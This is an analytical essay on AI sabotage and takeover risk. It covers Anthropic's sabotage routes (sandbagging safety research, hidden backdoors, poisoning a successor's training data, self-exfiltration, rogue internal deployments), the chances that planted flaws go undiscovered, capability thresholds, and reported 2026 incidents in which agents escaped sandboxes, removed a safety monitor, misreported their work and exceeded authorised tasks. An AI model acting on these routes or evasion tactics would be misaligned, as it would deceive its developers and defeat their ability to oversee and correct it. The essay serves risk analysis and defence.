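Anthropic's risk assessments concentrate on this possibility. In its February report, Anthropic described eight routes by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, and it kept the same eight in August. None of them is a catastrophe in itself, but Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to pass through one of them or something similar.

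The table's middle columns give Anthropic's judgement of how often Claude Opus 4.6 would have had to misbehave on each route and how difficult its hardest act would have been. The last column is an inference from Anthropic's descriptions.

| Route | How often | Difficulty | What a later system could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforming throughout safety research | Often | Low | Late or weak safeguards |
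| Sabotaging selected safety research | Rarely | High | A developer that trusts a flawed result |
| Hiding backdoors in code | Rarely | High | A way into the developer's systems |
| Poisoning a successor's training data | Sometimes | Moderate | The earlier model's aims |
| Copying itself out and running elsewhere | Rarely | High | An accomplice outside the company |
| Running a lasting rogue deployment inside the company | Sometimes | High | An unmonitored accomplice with access to computing power |
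| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varies | Varies | Similar openings at other companies |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Often | Moderate | A slower or weaker response |

Most of these routes would make some stage of the probability chain easier for a later model. Backdoors and weak safeguards would help it act undetected, a rogue deployment could help it obtain computing power, and misleading advice to officials could weaken the response it would have to outlast. The case for a wide gap depends on defenders remaining as strong as they are now, but an earlier model may have spent months weakening them.

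Corrupting safety research is probably the most important example, because the research determines how well the developer can control every later model. Suppose a coding agent helps test a new monitor and alters a few results so that the monitor appears to catch 95% of attacks when it catches only 60%. The developer then relies on that monitor for the agent's successors. The agent has gained no power and doesn't need to survive, but a later schemer will face a weaker defence than the developer believes.

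Selective sabotage of this kind is difficult because the agent has to find an experiment that matters and change its outcome without anyone noticing. Anthropic also tries not to rely too heavily on any single experiment, and it examines findings more closely as it comes to depend on them.

Constant underperformance is much easier, since the agent only has to write somewhat worse code or suggest somewhat less promising ideas. In February, Anthropic thought this was unlikely to make any experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long, because people still took part in every critical piece of research. At four times the length, a safeguard that should take three months would take a year, and the company might have trained several new models in the meantime.

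Anthropic expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of its safety research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by November, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI, although human researchers remained in control. If AI speeds up work on model capabilities while quietly slowing safety research, safeguards could fall behind without any dramatic failure.

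A model that tampers with its successor's training data could pass on its aims directly. For example, an agent that writes training examples might include some that teach the next model to behave badly in certain situations.

A rogue deployment makes other kinds of sabotage easier because copies of the model can carry them out unmonitored. Anthropic rated its monitoring only a weak protection against rogue deployments, noting that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. The small, fragile deployments that METR considered plausible in early 2026 might not last long enough to carry out further sabotage, but they wouldn't have to defeat anyone outside the company.

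### What the later model must share with the earlier one

The delayed route works only if the later model uses what the earlier one did. How much the two models must have in common depends on the kind of sabotage.

Corrupted safety research requires the least. Any later model with harmful aims can exploit a weak monitor, even if it has never heard of the earlier model and wants something different. But the later model must have developed harmful aims of its own, because if it is honest, there is no misconduct for the weak monitor to miss.

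The earlier model also needs a reason to help. A model that wants a particular future gains little if a successor with different aims takes over. It might still prefer a badly controlled successor if it expected its developer to oppose its aims anyway, but that would be risky. An agent that underperforms because it dislikes some kinds of work could do the same damage without any plan for what comes next.

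A model could poison its successor's training data to give the successor the same aims. Anthropic thinks this would require far more data than a model can produce in one conversation, so many separate copies of the earlier model would have to cooperate. Anthropic also expects that ordinary training would overwhelm the bad examples if they were too subtle, and its filters or staff might find them if they were more obvious. In February, its automatic filters covered much of its training data, but not all.

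To use a backdoor, a later model has to find an opening that people have missed, which it could do if the earlier model left a clue or if both models think alike. The later model also can't be too weak or too strong. One that is much better at hacking than the people who wrote the code could probably break in without help, so a backdoor is most useful to a model somewhat more capable than the one that planted it.

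A rogue deployment avoids the handover if it survives until it can use or assist a stronger model. Otherwise, it has to win over a successor that may be loyal to the developer and report the rogue deployment.

Coordination between copies leaves evidence. Anthropic argued in February that if complex plans spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one person would probably see them, because the copies can communicate only in plain text that people or software may read. The Hugging Face incident makes this less reassuring, because OpenAI staff saw some of the agents' messages weeks before the company recognised their importance. OpenAI's test environment differed from Anthropic's everyday work, but at any company someone has to understand the messages as well as see them.

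### The chances of discovery

Delay spares the first model a confrontation with the world, but it gives people more time to discover the sabotage. If they have a chance d of finding a planted flaw each month, and the months are independent, the flaw survives for n months with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ.

| Monthly chance of discovery (invented) | Survives 6 months | Survives 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 78% |
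| 10% | 53% | 28% |
| 30% | 12% | 1% |

If such flaws each have even a 10% chance of being found and removed each month, nearly three-quarters will be gone within a year. That chance may also rise, since Anthropic expects its methods for auditing models to improve. But repeating an audit method will not help if it cannot detect the flaw.

A model could plant several flaws, but whether this helps depends on how people react when they find one. With five independent flaws and a 10% monthly chance of finding each, the chance that at least one stays hidden for a year is 81%. That gives the model a good chance of success if people treat every discovery as an isolated bug. But if one discovery leads them to search for the others, the model may need all five to stay hidden, and the chance of that is about 0.2%.

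Anthropic relies on the second kind of reaction. It thinks catching even a small share of attempts at selected sabotage or backdoors would probably be enough, because it would then look for the rest. It also says people could reverse most of the harm from selected sabotage if they caught it reasonably quickly. Both arguments depend on investigators recognising sabotage, but an agent's deliberate bug can look exactly like an accidental one.

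The delayed route is plausible but far from certain. It is most plausible when a model does deliberately poor safety research, which needs no shared aims or messages between models and is hard to distinguish from ordinary mediocre work. It is less plausible when successive models must carry out an elaborate plan over years. The route also doesn't show that a model at the subversion threshold is close to being able to take over, since the stronger system still has to do the hardest part.

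### Distance in capability and distance in time

A large difference in capability may take little time to close if models are improving quickly. If two thresholds differ by a factor of k on some measure, and models double on that measure every T months, the gap lasts

T × log₂(k) months.

Suppose a model needed a time horizon of 20 hours to subvert a company's oversight and 200 hours to take over. Both figures are invented. The time horizon would have to double about 3.3 times (log₂ 10) to increase tenfold from the first threshold to the second.

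| Assumed pace | Doubling time | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2024 | 89 days | About 10 months |
| Tenfold growth per year | About 110 days | 12 months |
| A doubling every four months | Four months | About 13 months |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 131 days | About 14 months |
| METR's older estimate | Seven months | About 23 months |

The estimates of 89 and 131 days come from the January update to the tasks and methods that METR (2026) uses to measure time horizons. The update also raised the estimated time horizons of several recent models and lowered those of older ones, which made progress look faster. The tenfold annual pace comes from *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

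More recent evidence points in both directions. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own capability index, as The Indian Express reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A gap that would have taken two years at the old rate would take about 13 months at the new one, or between 9 and 16 months across that interval. (This multiplier shouldn't be applied to the times in the table, because some of those doubling times may already include part of the acceleration.)

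Outsiders can check only part of this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

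Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecast from METR's trend. If takeover depends on messy real-world work, the gap between the two thresholds may last much longer than the table suggests. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data.

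Faster progress also makes the delayed route more likely to work, because people have less time to find the flaws that earlier models planted. If people have a 10% chance of finding a flaw each month, it has about a 25% chance of surviving a 13-month gap and a 35% chance of surviving a 10-month gap.

It also gives developers fewer opportunities to repeat their safety assessments. In February, Anthropic wrote that a new model could cast doubt on the company's conclusions if its reasoning had improved as much as that of leading models did over three months in early 2025. Even at that older pace, a gap of 10 to 13 months would include three or four such improvements, and after each one developers would need a new argument that the model could not deceive its assessors.

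The gap can also narrow while models stay the same. If companies give agents more robots, money and permissions, takeover becomes easier for existing models. Better security and plans for shutting down data centres make it harder. A calculation based only on model improvement leaves out these changes.

### Why time horizon is not a scale of takeover ability

The conversion into months uses an invented figure for the gap between the two thresholds. Nobody knows what time horizon a takeover would require, or whether any single number would describe it.

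The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. A takeover would require a model to deal with opponents who hide information and change their plans, and to make decisions whose results might not become clear for months.

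The usual figure also describes a 50% success rate, which is poor for a plan with many essential steps. A model that attempted ten independent tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, would complete all ten about 0.1% of the time. It could do better by noticing its mistakes and trying again, but only if those mistakes didn't alert anyone.

A long plan may require a shorter time horizon than its total length suggests. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could work on them at the same time. A takeover might include a lot of work like this, such as searching for weak servers. The parts that copies could not easily divide, such as deciding when to act and adjusting to how people respond, would probably determine the time horizon needed.

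Tenfold steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A step from 20 to 200 hours could be harder or easier than either.

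Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer, which always mark the same difference in temperature. If he is right, even the claim that two thresholds are "far apart" in capability has no precise meaning. Researchers can still ask whether a model with certain skills could complete certain tasks, and how long earlier models took to acquire such skills.

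Finally, abilities may reach the required level at different times. METR has found similar exponential trends in several kinds of work, but with very different starting points. If models' horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than their horizons for software, and both double every four months, visual skills lag by 21 to 27 months. An AI that needed such skills for a takeover would have to wait for them, unless it could persuade people to do that part of the work.

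### The 40-hour warning level

The nearest thing to an official figure comes from an online discussion of a website that tracks progress towards AI takeover. The site had set 100% on its autonomy scale at a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts eight hours. A METR staff member objected that METR did not consider this enough autonomy for takeover and that its "working lower bound" was 40 hours.

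When someone asked whether this was METR's official view, the reply was that "working lower bound" might be too strong, and that 40 hours might be better described as an initial guess at a warning level. The guess concerned two dangers short of takeover: models that copy themselves and survive without permission, and models that speed up work tenfold. The new figure had already begun to replace the old one on the website, and the change was completed on 29 January 2026.

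The staff member didn't know the exact reasoning behind the number but offered one consideration. People can hardly start a viable company with a plan that takes only a week of work. To do something comparable while constantly evading detection, an AI with a 40-hour horizon would have to use advantages that people lack and overcome weaknesses such as poor performance against opponents. This is a sensible reason to start worrying at about 40 hours, but it isn't a reason to expect takeover at that point.

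By May 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR could measure. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR therefore could not have confirmed that a model had reached the 40-hour level.

Going from 16 to 40 hours takes only about 1.3 doublings. If a model had a true horizon of 16 hours in May and horizons doubled every four months, later models would have reached 40 hours in October. But estimates near the limit may be too high. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for uncertainty about how long tasks take people might lower the estimates for leading models by about 30%, and could not rule out as much as 60%. A 30% reduction would move the date to December, and a 60% reduction to March 2027. Models may have passed the warning level in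 2026, but these estimates are too uncertain to confirm it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure", updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

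Poor judgement should make takeover considerably harder, since a model would have to choose among unfamiliar plans without an automatic score to show which were working. It should also make it harder to sabotage selected experiments, because the model has to recognise which ones matter. But a model needs little judgement to do slightly worse work throughout a safety project, so poor judgement may delay takeover without preventing the model from weakening the defences against it.

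## Whether the threshold should mark the limit of safe capability

A developer can treat the subversion threshold as a ceiling and refuse to build or use any model above it, or treat it as a trigger and require any model that crosses it to meet further conditions. The arguments for setting the threshold low support both uses, but some of the objections apply mainly to a ceiling.

### The case for a low line

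A developer can test whether an AI has reached the subversion threshold, which it can't do for the higher threshold of takeover. A failed test does little harm, because if the red team's agent beats the monitor, the developer can improve the monitor and try again.

Mistakes are also easier to survive if developers stop at the subversion threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover requires ten times as much ability as subversion, and that testers may underestimate a model's ability by a factor of three. A developer that stops at the subversion threshold could have a model with three times the ability needed for subversion, but the model would still have to improve more than threefold before it could take over. If a developer waits for the takeover threshold and makes the same mistake, its model will be far past the point where people could respond. The developer could leave a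 margin by stopping earlier, but it would need to know where the takeover threshold is.

A low threshold also leaves time to build better safeguards. Four weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, it was still moving work on its next model, Astra, to more secure environments, and a significant number of jobs could not restart until the move was complete.

The developer also does not have to predict how a takeover would go. Many takeover plans that start inside an AI company can work only if overseers miss the first step, so safeguards that catch such steps also protect against plans nobody has thought of.

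The threshold gives early warning only if the tests for it happen early. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wider internal use of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) concludes that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual rollouts, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This fits the definition of R, which can rise whenever an agent gets more access.

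### Useful models above the line

Treating the threshold as the limit of safe capability would rule out many useful models that pose little danger. The leading models of 2026 can probably evade basic oversight some of the time, yet most of their work is harmless. A company that gave up all these models would lose a great deal to prevent a harm that might never have happened.

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what it prevents. If a response costs C and lowers the chance of a harm H by Δ, it pays for itself when

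Δ × H > C.

Suppose extra monitoring costs $20 million and a halt costs $500 million (both figures are invented). Suppose also that the harm is $1.4 billion, the lower boundary of what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control. Monitoring is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than 1.4 percentage points, while a halt would have to lower it by about 36 points to be worthwhile. But if the harm is extinction, which they value at about $550 trillion on the same scale, a halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by one in a million.

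The objection is therefore much stronger against an automatic halt at a line based on billion-dollar harms than against a requirement for more monitoring. Its strength depends partly on the dispute over distance. If an undetected act by today's model could help a later one take over, the developer should count part of that larger harm too. The one-in-a-million figure needs caution because nobody can estimate such small probabilities, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile if H is large enough.

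### Harm without evasion

A model below the threshold can still contribute to a disaster if people willingly hand power to AI systems. A control evaluation would not detect this, because the overseers would have approved every step. In November, Business Standard reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, were among those insisting that people keep control over the direction of AI, and that rivals had criticised Anthropic as too ready to let AI make decisions that belong to people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the allegation "absurd". He accepts more autonomy for tasks such as drug discovery, but said it may need limits in alignment research and the development of more capable AI.

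Theft is another gap, since a low R depends on safeguards that thieves leave behind.

Safety research can also go wrong when everyone accepts it in good faith. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in November, as warning that a model could corrupt research in ways that look like ordinary work. A model that did this deliberately would be evading oversight, so R should include it. An honest mistake could do the same damage, and a red team that orders a model to commit sabotage won't learn how often it makes such mistakes.

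Defenders of the threshold can reply that other rules should cover these harms. Companies can protect model weights against theft, and independent researchers can repeat the experiments that safety depends on, exposing some honest errors as well as some sabotage. No test of a model can settle which decisions to delegate to AI, because that is a political question. This reply is a reasonable defence of the threshold as one rule among several, but defenders who make it concede that a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe.

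### Careless rivals

The threshold depends on each developer's own safeguards, so a careful company can satisfy it while a careless one creates most of the danger. Suppose five companies use equally capable models. Four have strong safeguards and an R of 0.5% each, while the fifth has weak ones and an R of 15%. If every model tried to cause harm, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

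1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.85 ≈ 16.7%.

If the four careful companies halve their risk, the total falls only to 15.8%. If the fifth improves its safeguards enough to lower its own figure to 4%, the total falls to 5.9%. (All these values of R are invented.)

If the threshold didn't take safeguards into account, all five companies would get the same result, and it would be harder to see which one most needs to change. But no company can make a rival improve, and a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Common minimum safeguards would help with both problems. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, including shared safety measures and common approaches to testing. Countries would still have to agree on the standards and enforce them.

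Safeguards can be just as uneven within one company. The July tests lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses on its public products. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Outside testers may have even weaker protection, and in August OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to those running higher-risk work with Astra.

### Leaving out propensity

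The threshold does not depend on how a model has behaved. The usual reply is that R limits the risk from scheming whatever the model's goals are, and that good behaviour is weak evidence.

Mythos Preview illustrates another problem with relying on good behaviour. Anthropic said its best-aligned model could also be its riskiest, and compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because she leads them on harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that climbers choose their risks, whereas people exposed to AI are more like passengers on a plane. Their objection about who bears the risk is fair, but Anthropic is still right that a better-behaved model can be riskier if it is more capable. If the chance that a model attempts harm falls from 4% to 2% while its chance of success rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of harm rises from 0.04%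 to 0.1% (again with invented numbers).

Bad behaviour deserves more weight than good behaviour, because a scheming model has much more reason to fake good conduct than misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview simulated tasks in which sabotage was already under way. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that the model continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly. It may have done so because it recognised that the tasks were simulated, but a developer would be unwise to assume this.

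A sensible compromise is to count bad behaviour fully against a model but good behaviour only a little in its favour. A developer could then restrict a model that misbehaves even if its R is acceptable, without accepting a dangerously capable model just because it passed its behaviour tests.

### What can follow a crossing

When a model crosses the threshold, its developer can strengthen the safeguards, narrow the model's access, look for positive evidence of alignment, or halt. Each option has a different effect on which models are both useful and safe.

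Suppose a company plans four coding agents, each more capable than the last, and accepts a 1% risk. Even Agent 1 can do the job if it has full access. The percentages are invented and represent upper limits on the risk from deliberate harm.

| Response | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Useful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.5% | 5% | 15% | Agent 1 |
| Stronger safeguards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12% | Agents 1 and 2 |
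| Narrower access | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4% | Agents 2 and 3 |
| Evidence that the chance of scheming is at most 10% | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 1.5% | Agents 1 to 3 |
| Halt after Agent 1 | 0.4% | Not built | Not built | Not built | Agent 1 |

Stronger safeguards make Agent 2 acceptable but help less with the later agents, which are better at evading them. Safeguards also cost money to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. An agent barely worth using at $100 a day may not be worth using at $120, so stronger safeguards can make some of the weakest useful models too expensive to use.

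Narrower access has a larger effect on usefulness. If the company stops its agents from changing training data or deploying code, every agent becomes safer, but in this example Agent 1 can no longer do enough to be worthwhile. The company needs a more capable agent to do the same work with fewer permissions.

Developers can separately restrict which customers use a model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable hacking configurations for vetted users. This makes misuse harder, but it does not reduce the risk from an agent working inside the company that built it.

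In the table, evidence of alignment widens the range the most, and it doesn't limit what the agents can do, so companies have a strong incentive to believe it. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face attack to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a perfect score on one test can't justify a figure like the 10% in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. About a month after the model's release, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during routine engineering work.

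A halt gives the developer time to try the other three measures, but it doesn't make any additional model safe. Models already in use remain as risky as before.

### What drove OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused different parts of its work for different reasons. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. It made that decision because of the agents' behaviour.

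A model's capability prompted the next pause. In early August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company was pausing internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack.

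On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Its reasons were the July incident, Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its internal research, so neither behaviour nor capability alone explains the pause. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, product work, most deployment and most research continued throughout the slowdown.

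The September pause again followed an incident, in which a research model reached the internet. This time OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, with internet access blocked.

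That exercise resembled a control evaluation, and OpenAI did not fully pass it. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a harder route that a determined agent could find. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

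Anthropic's pause also came after misbehaviour. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Mythos 5.

These incidents were evidence of capability as well as behaviour, but the companies obtained that evidence only after the safeguards had failed. A rule based on the subversion threshold would have called for something like OpenAI's September exercise before the tests that led to the July attack. A capability threshold for hacking was only a partial substitute. It prompted the restrictions on Astra, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on other models, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High.

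### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of behaviour it had observed in the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. However, it was less prone to what OpenAI called laziness, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

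A rule based only on capability might have allowed the release if the safeguards were strong enough, so OpenAI's decision supports the objection that such a rule leaves out something important. But testers could see these faults, and the same release standard could have let a scheming model through.

The decision also concerned public release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company set a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That makes sense for a product, but internal use matters at least as much for the subversion threshold.

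OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising evaluations. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

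OpenAI's November model was better at evading one kind of monitoring than its September model. Under the subversion threshold, that could be acceptable only if the other safeguards compensated for it. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened containment for internal training and testing, but similar alignment scores can't show whether this was enough. thezvi argues that they may even indicate a decline, because the results are less reliable when a model recognises more tests. He thinks monitors can still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts when they see both the model's reasoning and its actions, but doubts this will last.

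By late November, according to Business Standard's summary of an Axios report, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning whether their companies could safely release some of their most advanced internal models. Some favoured restricting access to these models, and others questioned whether their companies should train more capable ones before safety methods improved.
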